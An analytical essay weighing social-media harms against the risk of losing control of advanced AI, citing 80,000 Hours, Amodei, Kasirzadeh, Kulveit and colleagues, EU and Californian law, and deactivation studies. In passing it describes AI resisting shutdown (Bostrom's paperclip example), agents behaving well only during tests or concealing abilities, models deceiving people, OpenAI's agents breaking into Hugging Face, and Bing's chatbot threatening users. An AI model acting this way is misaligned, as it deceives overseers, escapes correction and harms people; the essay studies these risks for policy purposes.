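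People outside the AI companies have little evidence for judging the risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people at the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. The article says it would be reckless not to take such people seriously, since they see models before the public does, but it also calls their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

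Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he doesn't profit if his warning raises the company's value. That is a good reason to believe he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei have all worked at Anthropic, where they saw much of the same evidence and heard the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

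Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, replies that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This argument is weak, because people are intelligent enough to value chimpanzees and still destroy their forests. He also expects other powerful AI systems to help people fight back, which is more plausible if people still control those systems. But even if he is right on both points, it doesn't follow that platforms should come first. He worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

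### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problem

80,000 Hours gives the clearest institutional statement of this position in its current ranking of problems. It puts loss of control of advanced AI first, followed by the use of AI to concentrate power and then engineered pandemics, and calls the three "nearly tied". It ranks war between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change below these, and doesn't list platform harms.

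80,000 Hours gives three main reasons for ranking a problem highly: it is large, few people work on it, and more work would help. It thinks working on AI risks might plausibly do 100 times as much good as working on global health, because AI risks get less than 1% as much investment and could end humanity's future.

The ranking is weaker evidence about platforms than it may look. 80,000 Hours gives no estimate showing that platforms do less harm, so it gives someone who thinks that harm is very large no reason to change their mind. The ranking's top three are also nearly tied, so a modest change of mind about pandemics could move loss of control out of first place.

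It also wrote the ranking for people choosing careers, and calls its guide "unabashedly opinionated". It says the order depends on value judgments, and that an excellent opportunity to work on a lower-ranked problem is better than a mediocre one at the top. A lawyer who is good at child-safety cases might therefore do best to stay where she is. A government also has duties that a graduate doesn't have, such as policing fraud, and it can't abandon them just because it has found a more important problem.

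### Whether useful work is possible in time

AI may advance too fast for governments that wait to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In testimony to Canadian MPs, recorded on openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy called superintelligence the most pressing risk and urged them not to "repeat the mistakes of social media".

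But having little time to prevent a loss of control over AI is a reason to work on the problem only if somebody knows how to use that time. If nobody does, the money would do more good spent on catching online scammers.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He says it would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

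By his account, then, some of the people who were most worried in 2023 were asking for time that nobody could have used well. Even so, early funding could train people. 80,000 Hours says that many of the people it advised before 2020 to work on AI risks now lead teams in the field.

Some measures against loss of control can be tried now. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them as they learn, as they do with products. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying compliance. Amodei says in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Anthropic has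 delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

It is much harder to tell whether efforts to prevent loss of control are working than whether a vaccine works. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and says people in the field have "radical disagreements" about what to do. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe current methods cannot make generally capable AI safe, so the only answer is to stop building it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers even a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Soares is right, safety research at Anthropic may mostly reassure people while the company keeps building AI.

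A funder who can't settle that dispute can still look for work that would be useful whichever side is right. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. They could check whether a company had taken the precautions it promised or was obeying a ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His concern is a reason for governments to hire people who can read the evaluators' reports and act on them.

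### Earlier alarms

People have been warned before that there was almost no time left. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers have resigned from AI laboratories in recent years with warnings of catastrophe. If a new deadline replaces each one that passes, a government that always deals with the most urgent warning may never address the harms of today's platforms.

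When someone predicts a danger by a certain date and it doesn't arrive, that is a good reason to distrust their next date but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle's seals were right, even though shuttles had flown safely before *Challenger*. Sceptics have also been wrong about timing. In 2015, when Andrew Ng compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, few people expected AI to be writing most of the code at AI companies eleven years later.

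The latest warnings also rest on more evidence than the engineer's did. He was predicting self-improvement, whereas Amodei says it is starting to happen, and outsiders have investigated the Hugging Face attack. But Amodei's botnet forecast is hard to test because it concerns what a swarm could be capable of within 6 to 12 months, so he won't necessarily have been wrong if no botnet has appeared by September 2027.

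A government could decide beforehand what would change its priorities. It might assign extra staff to advanced AI for two years, and agree to move them to work on today's platforms if AI agents still can't carry out long research projects without human help by then. It would have to write this commitment down at the start, before anyone proposes a later deadline.

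## The case for treating them as one problem

A third group wants to treat platform harms and loss of control as one problem. Its members make two claims that are easy to confuse. The causal claim is that platform harms make a later catastrophe more likely, so anyone who fears the catastrophe should want the platforms fixed. The practical claim is that the same laws and research would reduce both dangers, so a government can work on them together.

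The harms of today's platforms could make losing control of advanced AI more likely, even if the two problems need different remedies. The same remedies could also help with both problems, even if neither makes the other worse.

### How platform harms might raise the later risk

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the fullest account of the causal claim. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not itself threaten humanity's existence but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use is also a risk factor, even if nobody ever builds a system with human-level general intelligence. They include facial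 recognition and tools for cyberattacks as well as recommender systems, so only some of their routes to catastrophe begin with platforms.

The two problems are linked partly through what people know. Ranking by engagement favors emotional and often angry posts, and it can gather like-minded people into groups that propagandists can easily reach. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to build large groups of this kind, then gradually made their members more receptive to disinformation. A public that can't agree on the facts copes badly with an emergency, as happened when anti-vaccine conspiracy theories spread during the COVID-19 pandemic.

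If voters become more polarised, their representatives may also stop compromising, which would make it harder to pass laws on any pressing problem.

Large companies can also resist governments directly. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on the site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The parties later reached an agreement. A company willing to restrict or threaten to withdraw its services over payments for news might do the same over safety rules for AI.

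The last route is conflict between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may skip safety precautions and divert money from dealing with other dangers. Platforms play only a small part in this, mainly by carrying disinformation campaigns that add to the mistrust between states.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw all these connections in a diagram. Arrows run from social media to pandemics, environmental disaster and a general weakening of political decisions, but the only arrow that leads directly to AI escaping control comes from the arms race. On their account, platforms affect the risk of losing control of AI only by making countries worse at governing themselves. They call any attempt to read the relative size of the risks from the diagram "speculative at best", but tentatively suggest that relations between states matter most, because these affect five of the six sources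 of existential risk they consider. A funder who took the diagram literally would work on the rivalry between the United States and China before working on social media.

### From an angry feed to a failed treaty

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators agree on a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI models, but the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the vote, rejects it. What would have to be true for engagement ranking to have caused the rejection?

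There is good evidence that engagement ranking can favor posts that make people angry, but researchers disagree about whether seeing more of these posts makes voters much more hostile to the other party.

The hostile voters would then have to elect senators who refuse to compromise, or frighten sitting senators into refusing. Hostile voters plausibly do this, but the American parties were moving apart well before Facebook existed, so platforms can explain only part of the divide.

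The refusal to compromise would also have to decide the Senate's vote on the treaty. Partisan hostility does the most damage to proposals that the parties have taken opposite sides on. If most voters in both parties feared AI, the Senate might ratify the treaty even while the parties were hostile to each other. Senators might also reject it because they didn't trust China to comply, or because AI companies had lobbied them, and then a calmer feed would have made no difference. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this step is plausible, but they give no example of polarisation blocking a law against an existential risk.

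Finally, the treaty would have to be one that worked. Nobody has evidence about that, because no such treaty has ever been in force.

Even if ranking favors angry posts, the argument still depends on four doubtful steps: that the posts make voters more hostile, that hostile voters make senators less willing to compromise, that this decides the vote, and that the treaty would have reduced the risk. If each step has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. So people who find every step reasonable can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

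This calculation covers only one route, and the others could add to the total. But platforms may also reduce the risk in some ways. For example, social media spreads warnings about AI, which could make a treaty more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the benefits of AI, so their map doesn't show whether AI's net effect on existential risk is good or bad.

### Collapse without a takeover

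In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about existential risk were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes him in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an example of a division she thinks is mistaken. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms leave society too weak to recover from a shock it would once have survived.

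She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing forgeries have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments have too much trouble at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

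Platform harms are one source of the distrust in this scenario, but the catastrophe doesn't require any AI system to escape human control. If Kasirzadeh is right, platform harms may be worse than they look, because they could contribute to a collapse. It doesn't follow that they make loss of control more likely. A comparison of the two problems should count the risk of such a collapse once, on the platform side, in proportion to how much platforms contribute to it.

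Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Her scenario is a thought experiment. She gives no probability for it and says researchers need simulations to test the idea further.

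*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that comes closer to loss of control. It argues that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Where a government gets its money from oil instead of taxes, citizens tend to have less influence over it. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, citizens everywhere could lose their influence too. Companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Humanity could permanently lose its say over the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

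Feeds appear in this argument as an early example of what AI might do to culture. Recommendation algorithms have already helped make content more addictive, and people who make videos cater to the algorithms' quirks. But the main danger it describes is that AI will replace people, and Facebook can't replace its users, because it would have nobody to show advertisements to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also traces gradual loss of control through jobs. In its flowchart, capable AI spreads, people lose paid work, and eventually they can't afford to live. Someone mainly worried about this should probably work on jobs, taxes and political representation before working on Instagram's harms.

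In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In reality, people organise, change their minds and start political conflicts. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI may cause upheaval before the AI itself arrives.

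Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that each attempt at protection can fail in turn. For example, voters might ask the state to support workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The state would then have power over people who depend on its payments and no longer fund it through their taxes.

The history of platforms partly supports each side. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, people complained about it and its competitors, and the European Union passed a major law on platforms, the Digital Services Act, in 2022. People did react, as Jedlička would expect, but the law took 16 years. Whether a similar delay would be fatal with AI depends on how quickly people lose the power to react.

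### A feed as a small alignment problem

The case for treating them as one problem is technical as well as practical. A platform's feed already has a simple form of the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

A video platform can't measure whether a video improved somebody's evening, so its engineers choose something they can measure, such as minutes watched. They train a model on records of past behavior to predict how long each user will watch each video, and the videos with the highest predictions appear first in the feed. Suppose a man means to be asleep by eleven but watches football clips until one in the morning and regrets it the next day. The platform still counts those two hours as a success and shows him more clips the next night.

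Brauner and Chan give an example from medicine. An American health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and its algorithm used the past cost of a patient's care to measure need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them, which nobody had intended. The developers had picked a number that was easy to find but differed from what they cared about.

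The same mistake could be far more dangerous in an agent that makes plans. Kasirzadeh retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system can't make paperclips when it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It can also make more paperclips by controlling more resources, including the ones people need to live.

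An ordinary recommender system has a badly chosen goal but doesn't plan. It scores videos without working out what would happen if engineers replaced it. If Instagram switched to a chronological feed, the old ranking model wouldn't resist. Researchers who improve feeds can learn how to measure what people want, and how hard it is to persuade a company to give up a profitable substitute for it. They learn much less about catching an agent that behaves well only during tests.

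Engineers also know what a recommender system is supposed to maximise because they specify it, whereas an agent may pick up aims during training that nobody intended. Giving the agent a better objective doesn't guarantee that it will pursue it, so better measures of what people want would solve only part of the problem.

Some recommender systems are closer to agents than others. A system optimized to keep someone watching for months, not just the next minute, could do better by changing what that person likes. Someone whose tastes become narrower and more predictable may be easier to keep on the site. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research suggesting that recommender systems can shift preferences in this way, and Kasirzadeh worries about AI assistants inside recommender systems that adapt their persuasion to how each person responds. Research on these systems should apply to advanced AI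 better than research on other recommender systems does, because both can succeed by influencing the people meant to judge them.

The problem with a feed is often commercial. A company may know that a man regrets watching clips until one in the morning, and still leave the system alone because it sold advertisements during the two hours he spent watching. A law might make the company change the system, but better alignment research wouldn't.

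### What the laws share

Brauner and Chan trace the harms of AI to two causes that they think also create the risk of extinction. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition encourages companies to release them too early, with little accountability if something goes wrong. Their examples include Microsoft's rushed Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users.

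They propose more public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human oversight of critical decisions, and a shift in spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society. These proposals are for AI in general, and some fit platforms better than others. A government won't learn what TikTok shows a teenager by monitoring large training runs, and human reviewers couldn't approve every item in billions of feeds. Audits are more promising because outsiders can inspect both feeds and AI laboratories.

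Some of these ideas are already law. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. The EU also has an AI Act, and its special rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California adopted a law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The table compares the three laws.

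| Instrument | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, most capable models | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | An independent audit every year, at the platform's expense | Developers evaluate their own models; the European Commission can also evaluate them | No compulsory independent audit; large developers publish their safety framework |
| Researchers' access to data | Approved researchers can obtain internal data to study risks to society | No comparable right | No comparable right |
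| Liability | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; users can seek compensation for damage from a breach | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general can seek |
| Whistleblowers | No protection of its own; staff depend on a general EU directive where it applies | Extends that directive to people who report breaches of the Act | Bars retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger |

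All three laws make companies assess the risks of their own products and disclose something about the results. The Digital Services Act goes furthest in letting outsiders check. California's law does more to protect insiders who report problems, and it explicitly covers a model that evades its developer's control. Legislators could apply the best parts of each law to the other problem, for instance by letting approved researchers study how AI agents behaved in a company's safety tests, and by protecting a TikTok engineer who reports that the company is hiding evidence of harm to children.

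The European Commission supervises both the largest platforms and the most capable models, though under separate laws, so officials who have learned to get useful answers out of Meta could help colleagues questioning OpenAI. That experience would help less with technical judgments. An auditor who can tell whether Instagram shows dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder may not be able to tell whether an AI agent is concealing its abilities.

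Kasirzadeh wants social and existential risks in one framework, yet she proposes different institutions for them. To prevent a sudden takeover, she recommends centralised control of advanced AI, like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government that followed her advice would have to fund both systems.

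### Choosing what to pay for

A law that made TikTok remove videos promoting self-harm would have done nothing to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. People who want to treat the problems together can reply that they mean rules about audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, which could cover both kinds of company. That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the practical claim, because most child-safety measures would no longer count as work on both problems.

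Content rules might make gradual disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that can shape culture gains a great deal of control over how its citizens understand the world. Someone who shares that worry could still support a rule that lets users choose their own ranking system, because it doesn't let the government decide what they see.

Even if platform harms do increase the risk of losing control, as the causal claim holds, reducing them may be an inefficient way to lower that risk. A town that wants fewer deaths in house fires could install brighter street lights so that fire crews find the right address sooner, but smoke alarms would probably save more lives for the same money. Similarly, a foundation that wants an AI treaty might do more by paying engineers to work out how countries would verify compliance than by trying to make American politics less bitter.

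A town may already be considering street lights to prevent road accidents and muggings, and helping fire crews arrive faster is one more reason to buy them. Similarly, work on platform harms can deserve some extra credit for strengthening the institutions that will have to deal with AI, on top of the fraud or misery it prevents now. How much extra credit depends on how likely it is that every step will happen, from improving social media feeds to agreeing on an AI treaty.

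A foundation also can't choose between grants just by knowing that the problems are connected. Suppose it could score the good that each grant does on a single scale. A team working only on the security of AI agents would score 10, and one working only on scam advertisements would score 9. A campaign for a law to audit all large technology companies would score 6 for its effects on platforms and 5 for its effects on advanced AI, for a total of 11. The foundation should fund the campaign, although each team does more good on its own problem. If the audits turned out to be worth only 2 for advanced AI, the campaign would score 8, and either team would be a better choice.

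These scores are invented, and a real foundation would need to measure both kinds of good on the same scale before adding them up. Supporters of the combined approach sometimes hope to avoid that comparison, but they can do so only when a shared policy takes almost no extra resources, as when a legislature that is already protecting whistleblowers at AI companies extends the protection to people who work for platforms. The regulator who enforces the law will still have to decide how many of her engineers should specialize in platform feeds and how many in AI agents.

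## How large the harms of platforms are

Nobody has calculated how much harm Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok do in total. Researchers know most about how platforms affect adult users' moods, and much less about how they affect teenagers, elections or countries at risk of violence.

Published figures also mix two kinds of harm. Gross harm is all the damage a platform adds, and net harm is what remains after subtracting the good it does. Suppose a restaurant gives ten customers food poisoning and a thousand others a pleasant dinner. Its gross harm is the ten poisonings, but the town might still be worse off without it. A health inspector who wants to stop the poisonings without closing the restaurant needs to know the gross harm, while someone deciding whether to close it needs to know the net harm.

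### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) directly tested what Facebook does to its users by paying some of them to stop using it for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited 2,897 participants through advertisements shown to 1.9 million users, and chose at random who would be paid to leave. Those who left watched more television alone, but also spent more time with family and friends. They reported being slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

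A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. On a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, it is typically about 2 points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.18 points. This conversion assumes that leaving Facebook changes people's life satisfaction about as much as it changes their mood, which may not be true.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

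Leaving Facebook improved this measure of mood by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Averaged over the two platforms, the improvement was equivalent to about 4 people in every 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the effect of leaving Instagram about 15%.

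The result for Instagram is less certain. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, mostly political, and with that many tests about three would look statistically significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Facebook result was still significant but the Instagram result wasn't. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. That fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

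Participants also spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes per day on it, but only about 9 fewer on their phones overall. Those who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total phone use. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the other apps people used instead. A woman who swapped Instagram for TikTok might feel about the same even if both apps were bad for her.

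Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those who did were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People who depend on it heavily would presumably have refused. Several of the researchers worked for Meta. However, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

### When Facebook came to college

When one student leaves Instagram, her friends still compare holidays and make plans there without her, so an experiment on individuals can't show what would happen if the whole group left. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer by studying the reverse, Facebook's arrival in whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. The researchers used its starting dates at 775 colleges and the results of a large national survey of student health.

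Their method compares changes over time between colleges. Suppose depression rises by 3 percentage points at a college that has just gained access to Facebook, and by 1 point over the same months at a college that doesn't have it yet. The researchers would attribute the extra 2 points to Facebook. This works only if depression would otherwise have followed the same trend at both colleges, an assumption they checked in several ways.

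"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at US colleges worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The harm was greater for students who might compare themselves unfavorably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus and missed campus parties.

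Facebook had no news feed in 2004, let alone one ranked by engagement, so the result may not apply to today's platforms. The study also leaves out benefits such as keeping in touch with distant relatives. Braghieri and colleagues say it doesn't show that social media is bad for people overall.

The table converts each result into points of life satisfaction, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points.

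| What changed | Who | Effect, in standard deviations | Approximate points, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | American adults | 0.09 better | 0.18 better |
| Left Facebook for five extra weeks, 2020 | American adults | 0.060 better | 0.12 better |
| Left Instagram for five extra weeks, 2020 | American adults | 0.041 better | 0.08 better |
| Left Instagram for five extra weeks, 2020 | American women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 better | 0.22 better |
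| Facebook arrived, 2004 to 2006 | American college students | 0.085 worse | 0.17 worse |

Someone who gained 0.12 points for a whole year would gain 0.12 WELLBYs, but nobody knows whether the improvement would last that long. People might get used to life without Facebook, or the benefits might grow as they found better things to do.

The average effect can also be small even if the effect on a few people is large. If leaving Instagram made most women no happier but cured one in a hundred of severe depression, the average improvement would be small.

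### Users who wish the product didn't exist

Economists usually measure how much a free product benefits people by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. If a student wants $50 to go without TikTok for a month, economists conclude that it is worth $50 a month to her. This $50 is her consumer surplus, the value she gets beyond what she pays.

But suppose she would be perfectly happy if TikTok had never existed. Once all her friends use it, staying away means missing jokes and invitations, which she would pay $60 to avoid. If she joins, she keeps up with her friends but wastes her evenings, and ends up $10 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist. She is right to join, because losing $10 is better than losing $60. She would have to be paid $50 to quit alone, so the usual measure counts a $50 benefit from a product that has made her $10 worse off.

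In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap and test whether people are in one. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Then they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, do the same. The questions involved real money, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

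The average TikTok user would have accepted $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. The two TikTok figures imply that, for the average user, being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than nobody having it. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone left. Most people who didn't use the platforms also wanted them gone. The usual measure of a product's value leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that a product affects only the people who use it.

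Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps to check whether the students simply disliked big technology companies or enjoyed the thought of other people putting down their phones. The students wanted to keep map apps, both for themselves and for everyone else.

The mass departure was less realistic than the individual one because the researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on Instagram's existence, so doubts about the mass departure probably didn't create the result. A bigger limitation is that college students may be unusually afraid of missing out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues acknowledge in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that children and older adults may feel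 differently. For example, a grandmother who uses Facebook to see photographs of her grandchildren is probably not in a trap.

Still, the usual estimates of how much people benefit from social media are unreliable. Multiplying $55 by the number of TikTok users would give an enormous estimated benefit, but for these students the benefit is actually negative.

### The dispute over teenagers

Nobody in these experiments was under 18, though most of the lawsuits and laws are about children. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He says these technologies cut into sleep and time with friends, broke up teenagers' attention and addicted some of them. He points out that the rise began in several countries at about the time smartphones spread,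 and that girls, who used social media more, did worse.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found a mix of no effects, small effects and inconsistent ones. Depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, so a correlation between the two would not show that social media caused the depression.

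Researchers disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Most studies compare individuals who use social media more or less, while Haidt's argument is about what happens when a whole generation moves its social life onto phones. A girl who stays off Instagram while her friends are on it may be at least as lonely as they are. A study comparing her with them would find no harm, even if all of them would be happier if nobody used it. The results from college campuses make this explanation more plausible, but they don't show that it holds for fourteen-year-olds.

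Recent reviews haven't settled how large the harms are. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025) combined ten experiments with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect of abstinence on mood or life satisfaction. But an effect as small as the one in the 2020 Facebook experiment could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

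Capraro and colleagues (2025) asked more than 120 researchers with different views to judge 26 claims. Nearly all agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that heavy use of phones and social media goes along with poor sleep and attention problems. They also agreed that evidence for remedies such as age limits is still preliminary.

In the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for teenagers today and whether it caused the decline that began in the 2010s. A regulator needs to answer only the first question. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media harms enough teenagers to affect the mental health of the whole population, which Odgers would dispute.

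An effect that psychologists consider small can still matter a great deal for public policy when it reaches millions of people. Facebook raised depression among college students by 2 percentage points. If a platform did the same to 10 million teenagers, 200,000 more of them would be depressed. If Odgers is right that platforms have little effect on the average teenager, the number might be close to zero. Any estimate of the total harm to teenagers should have a range at least that wide.

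### Scam advertisements

Financial harm is easier to measure than unhappiness. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta blocked an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged higher rates to advertisers that looked suspicious but fell below that threshold. Meta said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements.

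The $16 billion is what Meta expected advertisers to pay, not what victims lost. The losses could be larger, because a swindler who spends $1,000 on advertisements hopes to steal much more than that. But the $16 billion also includes advertisements for illegal casinos, even casinos that pay their winners.

Victims' reports give a lower figure. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they lost $1.9 billion in 2024 to frauds that began on social media. Many victims don't report a fraud because they are too ashamed or don't think it is worth the trouble. If only one dollar in ten were reported, the true loss in the United States alone would be $19 billion.

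Some of these frauds would have happened without Facebook, since scammers can also phone people. But advertising software helps them find likely victims cheaply, and Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Even if half of those scammers would have found their victims another way, Meta would still add a very large amount of harm.

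### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate.

For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was more or less the internet. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and said the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Later that year, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

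The mission asked for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, but it did not say how many people would have lived if Facebook had acted sooner. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and soldiers ordered to burn a village did not need posts to prompt them. Facebook contributed 100 of the 10,000 deaths if it was responsible for 1% of them, or 2,000 if it was responsible for 20%, and nobody has good grounds for choosing between these figures.

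Evidence from elsewhere makes a figure of zero unlikely. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies of the Russian network VK and of Twitter, which found that hate crimes increased as use of the platforms spread. Researchers could study those crimes statistically because there were many of them in many places. Genocides are too rare for that, so the platforms' share of the blame for one is unknown, but the harm from a single genocide could still outweigh much of the unhappiness that researchers have carefully measured.

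### Elections and hostility

Meta let outside academics run experiments on its platforms during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports one that, for three months, showed some users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil ones on Facebook. Their political views and their hostility to the other party hardly changed.

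In a related experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and again the users didn't become measurably less polarized. Leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether in the weeks before the election didn't make users measurably less polarized either.

That last result differs from the one in 2018, when Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook and those people became less polarized and knew less about the news. In 2020, television and other sources carried so much about the election that leaving one platform may have made little difference.

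These are good experiments, and they count against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes individual users much more hostile. They don't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A senator who has learned that insults spread well will go on insulting people even if a few thousand of her constituents see posts in chronological order. Newspapers that write angry headlines to attract clicks from Facebook won't stop either. And by 2020 many users had spent more than a decade on the platform, and three months away from engagement ranking might not undo the effects.

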